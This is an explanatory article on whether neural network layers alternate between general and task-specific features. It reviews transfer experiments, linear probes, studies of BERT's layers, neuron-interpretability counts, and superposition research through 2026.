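# Do neural networks alternate between general and task-specific features from layer to layer?

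## Layers, features and three patterns a network could follow

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a stack of simple calculations called layers. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the outputs are right. Because nobody sets these weights by hand, researchers then have to find out what the layers represent. Some of the features they find would help with many tasks, as the outline of an object helps with recognising dogs, chairs or handwriting. Others, such as the ear shape that separates two breeds of dog, help with little besides the network's own training task. An old question in the field is whether the widely useful features give way to the narrow ones once between input and output, or whether the two kinds alternate.

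### A photograph and a sentence on their way through

ResNet-50 is a common image classifier with about fifty layers. Its training task comes from the ImageNet competition, in which each photograph has one label from 1,000 non-overlapping categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). A photograph enters the network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. The first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, over the image. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. A large sum means the patch of image matches the filter's pattern. The layer then sets negative sums to zero. In this kind of network, one filter and the grid of values it produces count as one neuron. A layer's activation is all the numbers it produces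 for one input.

The next layer slides its filters over the first layer's activation instead of the pixels, so its neurons respond to combinations of patterns. Each later layer does the same with the layer before it. Deeper in the network, the grid shrinks and the number of neurons grows. Alain and Bengio (2016) list the sizes for ResNet-50 in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*: 28 by 28 positions with 512 neurons, later 14 by 14 with 1,024, and finally 7 by 7 with 2,048. The output step averages each neuron over the grid, combines the averages into 1,000 scores, one per category, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula.

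A transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, processes text through a similar stack of layers. Suppose it has to predict the next word after "The dogs that chased the cat". The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. In GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI, each list has 1,600 numbers. Every layer then reads from these lists and adds to their values. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls each token's running list, or vector, its residual stream.

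A transformer layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. At the position of "cat" it can give most of its weight to "dogs" and add to the stream the fact that the subject is plural. The feedforward part, or MLP, then works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector out to a wider list, typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result back down to the width of the stream. The entries of the wide list are the transformer's neurons, in the usage of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Apart from some rescaling, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

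$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its addition. The vector at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything that the layers so far have added, and a layer can erase earlier information only by adding its negative. After the last layer the output step, or unembedding, turns the vector at "cat" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With luck "were" gets a high one.

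Networks have different numbers of layers, so researchers who compare them usually give a layer's depth as a fraction of the total. For example, layer 24 of 96 in GPT-3 is at a depth of 0.25.

### General, clean and abstract

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Sometimes a single neuron represents it, but often it corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define features as directions in *Zoom In*. In the residual stream, directions are the only sensible unit. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the stream's axes, along with the matrices that connect to it, wouldn't change anything the model does, so its individual coordinates aren't special in the way neurons are, since the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Many researchers use the word "feature"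 only for properties that a person can interpret, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. That suits their purpose, but a property can be useful to a network whether or not anyone understands it, so whether features are interpretable needs to be checked rather than assumed in the definition.

*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) defines the generality of features learned on a task A as the extent to which they can be used for another task B. Generality therefore depends on the choice of task B. For example, a detector for pointed ears learned on house cats will help to recognize lynxes but not furniture. A task-specific feature is useful mainly for the training task. The definition is somewhat harder to apply to language models, because predicting the next token of any text draws on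 grammar, facts and arithmetic, so hardly anything falls outside the training task. For these models, a more useful contrast is between general features and features that are useful mainly for the imminent output, such as one that represents whether the next token begins with a capital letter.

A clean neuron has one function that a person can describe. A polysemantic neuron appears to have several unrelated functions. The standard example, from Olah and colleagues, is a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Whether a neuron counts as clean depends partly on the observer. Barez and colleagues note that a network may use a coherent concept for which people have no word, and a neuron for that concept would look messy to anyone working from a list of human labels.

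An abstract representation stays the same when surface details such as wording, language or camera angle change. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to dog heads whichever way the dog is facing. The equivalent in a language model might be a direction that is active when the text mentions a bank that lends money, in English or French, and inactive when it mentions the bank of a river.

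A feature can be clean, abstract or general without being all three, though a word like "high-level" can blur the differences. A neuron that responded only to Norwegian elkhounds would be clean, since two words describe it, and abstract, since it would respond to the dog from the front, from the side and in snow. It would not be general, because it would not help a network sort photographs of kitchens and staircases. The 1,000 output scores of an ImageNet classifier are the extreme case, since each has an official name and is specific to the training task. A detector for vertical edges, common in the early layers of image networks, is clean and general but hardly abstract, because it stops responding when the picture is tilted.

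A layer can also be general without being clean, as *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows with a short argument. Suppose a layer has one neuron for dogs and one for cars, so that a dog produces the activation (1, 0) and a car (0, 1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the dog's activation to (0.71, −0.71) and the car's to (0.71, 0.71), so the first neuron now responds equally to both. If the layer computes $f(x)$ and the rest of the network computes $g$, the rotated layer computes $Qf(x)$. Replacing $g(r)$ with $g(Q^{T}r)$, where $Q^{T}$ undoes the rotation $Q$, keeps the output the same for every input. The rotated layer can therefore serve every task the original could, but its neurons are much harder to describe. A single direction can also be general without being clean. For example, a weighted sum of forty textures and shapes might help with a dozen classification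 tasks even though no phrase describes what it measures.

### Probes and steering vectors

Researchers usually find out what a layer represents by using a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio introduced for this purpose. They run labelled inputs through the network, save one layer's activation $h$ for each, and train a small classifier, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, to predict the label from $h$ alone while the network stays frozen. The label can be any property for which they have data, such as the breed of a dog or the truth of a sentence. The classifier's accuracy on new inputs measures how well a weighted sum can recover that property from the layer, and repeating the process at every layer shows how accuracy changes with depth.

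High probe accuracy shows that the information can be read from a layer, but not that the network uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the difficulty to the set-up, in which researchers train the probe separately from the network, so its score does not show how the network reaches its own output. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) calls the resulting error "decoding from the retina", a term from neuroscience. A good enough decoder can identify objects from the retina's signals, but the retina does not recognise objects. The data processing inequality implies that, in a plain stack of layers, no layer holds more information about the input than the layer before it. Depth can still help by making the information easier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside a dump of raw hexadecimal code. The code contains more information,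 but a person could recognise the danger only from the picture. When probe accuracy rises with depth, it therefore shows that the information is becoming easier to extract.

Probes can mislead in other ways. A flexible probe may simply memorise its training examples, so careful researchers train a second one on randomly assigned labels and report the difference in accuracy, or selectivity. A probe may also latch on to something that merely accompanies the property, as word frequency accompanies part of speech. Failure is harder still to interpret, because another kind of probe might have succeeded; *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls it poor evidence of absence. To test for use, a researcher has to interfere with the network, for instance by deleting the probe's direction $w$ from the activation:

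$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

If performance then drops, the network was probably relying on something along that direction, though the deletion may have damaged other information too. If performance doesn't drop, the network may have relied on a second copy of the information, so Barez and colleagues warn against concluding that the network didn't use that information.

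A steering vector is added to a model's activations to change its output. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) run the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through a language model, record the residual stream for each just before a chosen layer, and subtract the "Hate" record from the "Love" record. They then multiply this difference by a chosen strength and add it to the stream at the same layer while the model processes an ordinary prompt. The remaining layers run as usual, and the weights don't change. If the text becomes affectionate, the direction has some causal effect on the output, which a probe alone can't establish. The direction may still be only one of several ways the model represents affection. Barez and colleagues make the same point about the direction that controls whether a model refuses a request.

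### What each pattern predicts

If the generality of each layer's features is plotted against depth, the one-way pattern is a curve that starts high and falls, gradually or abruptly, without rising again. Yosinski and colleagues inferred such a transition from the two ends of the network. First-layer features look much alike whatever the image dataset, while each output unit belongs to one class, so features must change from general to specific somewhere in between. This reasoning is sound about the ends but doesn't establish what happens in the middle.

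Under the rise-and-fall pattern, the curve has a single hump: features start close to the raw input, become general in the middle layers, and become more specific to the output at the end. The example sentence suggests why one might expect this of a transformer. The stream at "cat" starts with little more than the token "cat" and has to favour "were" by the last layer, so the model has to represent what it computes about dogs, chasing and plurals in the layers between.

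The repeated pattern is alternation in the strict sense, with general and task-specific stretches following each other more than once. It appears as a curve that falls, climbs again and then makes its last descent, so there are at least two peaks with a trough between them. The trough has to be deeper than the scatter between datasets or training runs, since almost any measurement over 96 layers will fluctuate. The pattern also has to appear in a measure of generality, because transformers alternate between attention and feedforward parts by design, and a quantity may zigzag for that reason alone. Two peaks in the share of clean neurons would be interesting, but they wouldn't show that generality itself alternates.

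Whether a network appears to follow the one-way or the rise-and-fall pattern may depend on the test. If a researcher retrains all the later layers for a new task, the earliest layers should look highly general, because they have discarded almost no information. If the researcher allows only a linear probe, the same layers can look poor, because a weighted sum of nearly raw pixels recognises very little. Measured generality in the same network could therefore fall with depth under retraining but rise and then fall under probing. A probe for the network's own training labels is less help in telling the patterns apart, since it should do best near the output under all three.

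### Why the depth matters for oversight

Developers can run a probe on a model's activations as it works, for example to flag deception, or add a steering vector to change its behavior. Both methods require choosing a layer, and a large model has dozens. If features become more general and then more task-specific just once, the middle layers are a natural starting point. If features only become more task-specific, a tool meant to work across many tasks belongs in an earlier layer, provided a simple probe can still extract the relevant information there. If features alternate repeatedly, there would be several good bands of layers separated by poor ones, and a developer who tried only every tenth layer could miss the best.

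Which layer is best also depends on its use. A monitor used in situations absent from its training data needs general features, and if it has to catch the same plan in English, Chinese and computer code, it also needs abstract ones. For an auditor who has to explain an alarm to someone else, clean features matter most. A layer close to the output may even be an advantage for stopping a particular sentence just before the model produces it. Steering involves a further trade-off, because a vector added at a late layer leaves few layers to act on it.

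## Transfer experiments on image and early language models, 2013 to 2020

The view that features progress in one direction, from general to task-specific, began with the observation that different image networks learn similar first-layer features. These included stripes at various angles, known as Gabor filters, which respond to edges, and blobs of colour. Both appeared even in networks trained on photographs without labels. They appeared so reliably that, according to Yosinski and colleagues, anyone who got something else would suspect a software bug.

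It was less clear how general the higher layers were. In 2013 and 2014 several groups took the higher layers of a network trained on a large dataset, reused them on a much smaller one, and got the best results of the time. The higher layers therefore had to be fairly general too. However, these groups mostly compared the copied layers with a network trained from scratch on the new dataset. This is a weak baseline, and a layer can beat it while being much less general than the layer below. Yosinski and colleagues set out to measure how much generality is lost at each layer.

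### Copying layers between two halves of ImageNet

The researchers divided the 1,000 ImageNet categories at random into two halves, A and B, with 500 categories and about 645,000 photographs each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. To test layer 3, for example, they copied the first three layers of network A into a new network and froze their weights. Layers 4 to 8 started from random weights and learned to classify the photographs in half B. If this hybrid, A3B, did as well as a network trained entirely on B, the three copied layers had to be general, at least with respect to B. The researchers built such hybrids for every number of copied layers $n$ from 1 to 7, both from A to B and from B to A. Each network took nine and a half days to train on a graphics processor, so each point on the curve is based on only a few runs.

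Random halves of ImageNet are similar tasks because related categories are split between them. For example, the dataset has 13 categories from the cat family, from tabbies to cheetahs, and each half gets six or seven on average.

A hybrid can also fail because the experiment separates layers of network A that learned together, regardless of the photographs used. To measure this effect alone, Yosinski and colleagues ran a control for every $n$. In B3B, for example, they copied the first three layers of network B, froze them, and trained new later layers on B again. Since the task stays the same, any accuracy that B3B loses must come from separating the layers and restarting the later ones. They also trained a second version of every hybrid and control, marked with a plus sign, in which the copied layers could continue learning, a process called fine-tuning.

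The network trained entirely on B got 62.5 percent of new photographs right. The frozen networks compare with it as follows:

| Layers copied | Loss in the control (B to B) | Loss in the transfer (A to B) | Main cause of the transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | none | almost none | – |
| 3 | some | slight | separated layers |
| 4 and 5 | largest | larger | separated layers |
| 6 | nearly gone | larger | features too specific to A |
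| 7 | nearly gone | about 8 percentage points | features too specific to A |

The last column comes from a subtraction. If $a$ stands for accuracy, the total loss with $n$ copied layers has two parts:

$$a_{B} - a_{AnB} = (a_{B} - a_{BnB}) + (a_{BnB} - a_{AnB}).$$

The first bracket measures the harm from separating the layers. The second measures the additional harm from using features learned for other categories, and only the second concerns generality. The split assumes that separation harms A's layers as much as B's. The experiment can't test this assumption, but it seems a reasonable approximation because the two halves are so alike.

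### Why the control curve dips and recovers

With one or two copied layers, the control performs as well as the original network. Its performance then drops, most of all at layers 4 and 5, and nearly recovers by layers 6 and 7. Yosinski and colleagues attribute the dip to "fragile co-adaptation", meaning that neurons in neighbouring layers adjust to each other during ordinary training. For example, a neuron in layer 4 might respond to both fur and gravel, and one in layer 5 might learn to cancel out the gravel. If layer 4 stays frozen while layer 5 restarts from random weights, training has to find that correction again, and many others like it. Good weights for the later layers exist, because the original network found them when all its layers trained together, but training doesn't find them again when half the layers are frozen. Near the output, only one or two layers have to be relearned,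 which is apparently easy enough.

The dip and recovery in the control's curve reflect how hard it is to resume training from a given layer. They aren't evidence that features alternate between general and task-specific, because the control's old and new tasks are the same, so the copied features can't be too specific to the old one. The dip also disappears when the copied layers can keep learning, and the fine-tuned controls perform about as well as the original network at every depth. An eight-layer network would also leave little room for several cycles.

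Surprisingly, the fine-tuned hybrids, which started with layers from A and then trained fully on B, did better than networks trained only on B. The improvement was 1.6 percentage points on average and 2.1 points when at least five layers came from A. Longer training doesn't explain this, since the fine-tuned controls trained for just as long without the same improvement. So a late layer can be a better starting point than random weights even when it is too specific to reuse without fine-tuning.

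Yosinski and colleagues then made the two tasks more different by putting 551 categories of man-made things in one half of ImageNet and 449 natural ones in the other. They used the dataset's hierarchy to sort most categories and sorted the remaining 68 by hand. With seven copied layers, accuracy fell by 25 points, compared with 8 in the earlier experiment. The gap between the two experiments widened with depth, so the choice of second task matters much more for late layers than for early ones. Even so, layers copied from the distant task worked far better than layers of random filters, which reduced accuracy to near chance when there were three or more.

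The idea also held outside image recognition. In *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018) trained networks with four hidden layers to compute the electric potential around a charge in a square box, moving the charge to create related tasks. They counted a layer as general if networks trained on different charge positions learned similar versions of it. The first layer was general and the later ones increasingly specific, and the copying method gave the same result where they tried both. This order was less clear in very wide networks, where the fourth layer became somewhat more general while the second and third became more specific. Magill and colleagues thought this might be caused by how such wide networks train.

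### Recurrent language models and transformers

Language models were the first serious exception to the one-way picture. In the late 2010s, they had two main designs, recurrent networks and transformers. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a running summary. The usual type is the LSTM, and several LSTMs can be stacked so that each layer reads the output of the one below. ELMo, a model from 2018, combined a left-to-right stack with a right-to-left one. BERT, released the same year, was a transformer that learned to fill in missing words from the context on both sides.

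In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) trained linear probes on every layer of both kinds of model, using seventeen tasks. Some tasks involve labeling a single word, for example with its part of speech or, for a preposition, its function (the "for" in "booked for two nights" marks a duration). One is to judge whether an event took place. "Jo didn't remember to leave" implies that Jo stayed, while "Jo didn't remember leaving" does not. Other tasks are to find where a phrase or a name begins and ends, or to decide whether one word depends grammatically on another or whether two expressions refer to the same thing. The models had learned only to predict words, so a layer that does well across all the tasks has general features in roughly Yosinski's sense. However, a linear probe is a stricter test than retraining several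 layers, as in Yosinski's hybrids.

Supertagging is a typical example. A supertag is a detailed label for how a word can combine with its neighbours, and tagging a whole sentence correctly is almost the same as parsing it. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent. Layer 0 is the word's vector before the model uses any context.

| Model | Layer 0 | Best layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
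| ELMo with four LSTM layers | 73.41 | 93.81 (layer 1) | 90.67 |
| ELMo with six transformer layers | 73.06 | 92.82 (layer 3) | 90.19 |
| BERT-base, 12 layers | 71.45 | 93.67 (layer 8) | 92.21 |
| BERT-large, 24 layers | 71.06 | 94.28 (layer 16) | 87.65 |
| OpenAI's 2018 transformer, 12 layers | 71.58 | 82.69 (layer 12) | 82.69 |

The first layer of the LSTMs was consistently the most transferable, and supertagging accuracy fell with each later layer. In the transformers, the best layer varied by task but was usually near the middle. The two ELMo versions make the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same task and text and differ only in architecture.

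The LSTMs and transformers differ less than this contrast suggests. Linear probe performance on the LSTMs also rises and then falls, since layer 0 is much worse than layer 1, and the one-way description fits them only if layer 0 is excluded. The fall is also slight compared with the rise. In the original ELMo, which has two LSTM layers, the average over a set of target tasks was 64.40 at layer 0, 79.05 at layer 1 and 77.72 at layer 2. The transformers differ in taking several layers to reach their peak, and in BERT-large the losses after the peak are also substantial.

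Liu and colleagues also tested task-specificity directly. They froze the activations of each layer of the ELMo models and trained a new output step on them to predict the next and previous words. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the prediction is spread over, so lower is better. In the LSTMs, perplexity improved from the bottom of the stack to the top, although the first two layers of the four-layer model nearly tied. In the transformer, the last layer was again the best, as expected, since it fed the output step during training, but the middle layers followed no steady trend. Across the models, layers that were better at predicting words did worse on the probing tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that a vector of fixed size can hold more of one kind of information only by holding less of the other.

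Their full results also contain one curve that resembles alternation. On part-of-speech tagging of web text, OpenAI's transformer scores 91.28 at layer 4, stays around 86.5 from layer 7 to layer 11, and returns to 90.87 at layer 12. But the same curve also drops by more than four points at layer 2 and recovers at layer 3, which looks more like an unstable measurement than a short task-specific stretch. On newspaper text, the score recovers by only about half a point at the last layer, and scores on nearly all the tests of relations between words keep falling there. If generality rose and fell repeatedly, the pattern should appear at the same depths across many tasks, which it does not.

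Different tasks peak at different layers, so "the middle" is an average. In BERT-large, part-of-speech tagging of newspaper text worked best at layers 13 and 14, supertagging at layer 16, judging whether an event happened at layer 19, and coreference (working out which expressions refer to the same thing) at layer 21. These layers are 54% to 88% of the way through the network. A learned weighted average of all the layers beat the best single layer on most tasks, so useful information was spread over many layers. Linear probes could not extract some of this information. For detecting grammatical errors with ELMo, a probe with one hidden layer scored 47.45, compared with 29.37 for a linear probe.

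### The order of linguistic tasks in BERT

One simple possible explanation for these staggered peaks is that the layers work like a traditional language-processing pipeline. Before neural networks took over, language software typically labelled parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, found the names, worked out who did what to whom, and finally resolved coreference. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported that BERT handles the same tasks in the same order from its lower layers to its higher ones.

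Their main measure is the expected layer. For each task they train a series of probes $P^{(\ell)}$, where each probe may use every layer from 0 up to $\ell$. The gain from adding layer $\ell$ is

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)}),$$

and the expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

$$E_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell} \Delta^{(\ell)}}.$$

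Suppose a probe scores 80 with layer 0 alone, then 90, 94 and 95 as layers 1, 2 and 3 become available. The gains are 10, 4 and 1, so the expected layer is $(1 \cdot 10 + 2 \cdot 4 + 3 \cdot 1)/15 = 1.4$. A second measure, the centre of gravity, uses one probe with access to all the layers and averages the layer numbers using the weight the probe learns for each layer.

The expected layer locates the point at which a task becomes solvable. It gives little evidence about whether later layers lose the information again, because the probes keep their access to the earlier ones. Tenney's ordering is therefore compatible with both a one-way and a rise-and-fall pattern in generality. It describes which kind of linguistic information becomes available at each depth, and suiting coreference doesn't make a layer more general or more task-specific. Liu and colleagues doubted that BERT's upper layers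 exist to encode meaning. They thought it more likely that some facts about meaning happen to help with predicting words and therefore appear near the output.

In individual sentences, BERT does not always settle low-level labels before higher-level ones. Tenney and colleagues traced a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs". The probe for names first labels Toronto as a place, then switches to an organisation, meaning the team, between layers 3 and 7. The probe for who did what to whom, supposedly a later stage, already identifies Toronto as the one acted on at layer 2 or 3. In another sentence, "china today" is the name of an organisation, and the labels for "today" change from a common noun and a date to part of a name between layers 3 and 5. BERT seems able to use higher-level labels to revise low-level ones, which a strict pipeline cannot do.

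In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) reproduced Tenney's measurements but disputed the interpretation. Tasks differ in how much text they require. A name may be three words long, while two mentions of the same person can be twenty words apart, and for several tasks the expected layer rises with that distance. If coreference examples tend to be long, coreference will appear to be handled in later layers even if its difficulty has nothing to do with meaning.

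They use names and grammatical dependencies to show how badly this can mislead. When the examples are equally long, BERT resolves dependencies at a lower expected layer than names, whatever the length. But if the test set has long dependencies and short names, the order reverses. By varying the mix of lengths, they could produce 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven tasks. The order is therefore far from arbitrary, but a single published ranking depends a good deal on the sentences in the test set.

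De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, found the broad sequence in Dutch as well, using a Dutch model and a multilingual one. But when they looked more closely at part-of-speech tagging, they found the information for that one task spread over different parts of the network. They recommend combining layers instead of choosing the best one, which agrees with Liu's weighted averages.

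Much of what researchers believe about which layers encode syntax comes from studies of BERT. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 studies of syntax in transformers published up to July 2025 and found that 58 percent of the results came from BERT and its variants. Only 19 percent of the studies intervened on a model to test whether it used the syntactic information they had found in it. Graichen and colleagues also summarise earlier reviews, which place much of the syntactic information in the middle layers.

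Results from newer models suggest that grammatical information persists across layers rather than appearing only at one stage. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, for a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". In English, linear probes recovered the inflection with 90 to 100 percent accuracy at nearly every layer. Accuracy on the dictionary form started at 80 to 100 percent and declined towards the output, and in Turkish it fell from 95 percent to 25. This decline is harder to interpret, partly because there are far more dictionary forms than inflections to choose from. Probes also did almost as well on randomly assigned labels as on the real dictionary forms, so they may have been memorising individual words.

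The largest model in this line of work is DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) tested it without training probes. They used pairs of sentences with the same grammatical structure but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush", and pairs of paraphrases. At each layer, they measured how close the paired sentences were relative to all the other sentences, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (nearest neighbours). Sentences with matching structure scored above 0.7 at every layer when the comparison preserved word order. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones.

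Acevedo and colleagues consider this a partial confirmation of the pipeline, since meaning emerges later than syntax but syntax remains alongside it. The result also agrees with work by Skean and colleagues (2025), who found signs of deeper linguistic processing in the central layers of current models. However, similarity between paraphrases measures how abstract a layer is and doesn't directly measure whether its features transfer to other tasks. Acevedo and colleagues had thought that this similarity might fall in the late layers, as the model shifts to producing its output, but it dropped clearly only in the last layer.

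## Individual neurons from early to late layers, 2017 to 2026

Probes and transfer tests measure a layer as a whole. A layer can do well on both even if none of its neurons is interpretable, so these tests can't show whether neurons become harder to interpret with depth. For several years many interpretability researchers believed that they did, with clear edge and curve detectors in the early layers and confusing neurons in the late ones, although the first large count of interpretable neurons had suggested the opposite trend.

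### Counting interpretable neurons in AlexNet

Bau and colleagues made that count in 2017 with Network Dissection, a method for labelling neurons automatically. They collected photographs with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, objects, parts of objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each neuron $k$ they then found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions. The positions above this threshold, scaled up to the size of the photograph, form a region $M_k$, which they compared with $L_c$, the pixels that show concept $c$:

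$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}.$$

The score is the number of pixels that the two regions share divided by the number in either, with both counts summed over all the photographs that have labels of the relevant type. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if its score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is less lenient than it sounds because the method keeps scores low. For example, if dogs fill 5 percent of the pixels and a neuron's region covers 0.5 percent, all of it on dogs, the score is only 0.1.

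To check the automatic labels, the researchers also asked people. Raters looked at the image patches that most excited each neuron in AlexNet, an early eight-layer image network, here trained to recognise places such as kitchens and coasts. Some raters wrote short descriptions, and others judged whether the descriptions fitted. The extended version of the work, by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, breaks down the neurons with valid descriptions by type:

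| Layer | Neurons | Interpretable to people | Colours and textures | Parts, objects and scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 (59%) | 55 | 2 |
| 2 | 256 | 126 (49%) | 98 | 26 |
| 3 | 384 | 247 (64%) | 108 | 137 |
| 4 | 384 | 258 (67%) | 91 | 158 |
| 5 | 256 | 194 (76%) | 35 | 151 |

The few neurons missing from the last two columns detect materials. The share of interpretable neurons dips at layer 2 and climbs to three quarters at layer 5. The dip may be due to chance, since the first layer has only 96 neurons. Part of the climb may come from the raters' vocabulary, because English has a word for a lamp but none for most textures. Raters agreed with other people's descriptions 91 percent of the time at layer 5 and 76 to 83 percent in earlier layers. The automatic labels are similarly biased, since they cover only the concepts on the list. The count leaves out AlexNet's last three layers,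 but there is no sign in the layers it covers that neurons become harder to understand with depth.

When Bau and colleagues rotated layer 5's axes at random, 80 percent fewer distinct concepts matched individual axes. A rotation loses no information, so training must have aligned concepts with individual neurons to some extent.

### InceptionV1 and superposition

The belief in messy late layers came largely from another network, InceptionV1, a 2014 ImageNet classifier with nine main blocks of layers. It became the standard network for researchers who study individual neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues were mostly optimistic about understanding it. The second block contains families of curve detectors, each responding to the same curve at a different angle. As a photograph of a curve is slowly rotated, one detector stops responding and the next starts. The researchers understood these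 neurons well enough to set all the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

Researchers could also follow some later circuits. In one, separate groups of neurons across several layers detect dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, and the two groups inhibit each other. Later neurons combine their outputs to detect dog heads facing either way.

But the seventh block contained the polysemantic neuron for cats and cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether its inputs shared some subtle property and rejected the idea, because their synthetic images for the neuron showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Neurons like this make circuits much harder to understand. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

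Olah and colleagues found a possible cause in one circuit. A neuron in the fifth block detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car signal spreads over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. The team called this superposition and proposed that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature a direction instead of its own neuron.

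A small example shows how this could work. Let $x_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its direction, of length 1. The layer's activation is $h = \sum_i x_i w_i$, and a later neuron that reads along direction $w_j$ receives

$$w_j \cdot h = x_j + \sum_{i \neq j} x_i\,(w_i \cdot w_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. Two neurons can hold three features, say cars, dogs and teapots, in directions 120 degrees apart, so that every product $w_i \cdot w_j$ equals −0.5. A photograph of a car alone then gives readings of 1 for cars and −0.5 for the other two. Each layer sets negative values to zero anyway, which corrects those two readings to 0. If the photograph shows both a car and a dog, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works best for features that rarely occur together. At least one of the two neurons has to respond to several features, which may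 be unrelated. Thousands of neurons can hold far more features per neuron, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

If networks do this, the grouping of concepts in a neuron is more or less arbitrary, and a researcher has to undo the packing before studying anything else. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a dictionary of directions $d_i$ and approximates each activation as

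$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

The dictionary can have many more entries than the layer has neurons, but training penalises the strengths $f_i$ so that most are zero for any one input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Much of the field then moved from studying neurons to studying dictionaries.

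### Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that he and his colleagues had misread their evidence. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. The original researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. For his main experiment, Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural features that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons were easily interpretable, as was most of the rest of the network.

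According to Cammarata, the original design caused the later layers to overflow, and weak tools made the result look worse. The tools can't be the whole explanation, because when he retrains the original architecture and uses better tools, its deep layers are still messy. This comparison is the essay's best evidence that the architecture matters. Its weakness is that "easily interpretable" is the judgement of a researcher who already has a view about the answer.

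Cammarata also revisits the two famous examples from *Zoom In*, as 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* for the Chinese technology site Leiphone. Researchers often study a neuron by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels to maximize the neuron's response. ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that this process tends to add whiskers and fur whatever the neuron detects. Cammarata's team therefore kept the activations from synthetic images close to those from real photographs, and also looked at what suppresses each neuron. The supposed cat and car neuron then responded to V shapes, including fox faces, flames and jets of water from a fireboat, while round things suppressed it. The "dog" neurons that carried the car signal detected objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. Their output went to both car and dog circuits later in the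 network.

This contradicts what *Zoom In* reported about the first neuron, so one of the interpretations must be wrong. The flames and water jets are good evidence for the new one, since they have nothing to do with cats or cars. But "V shape" is a description loose enough to fit almost any set of images. A stricter test would show the neuron cats and cars without the V, and plain V shapes without cats or cars. The case against the car circuit is more direct. Superposition requires some later neuron to recover the car from the combination of dog neurons, and Cammarata finds that no neuron uses that combination. He also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

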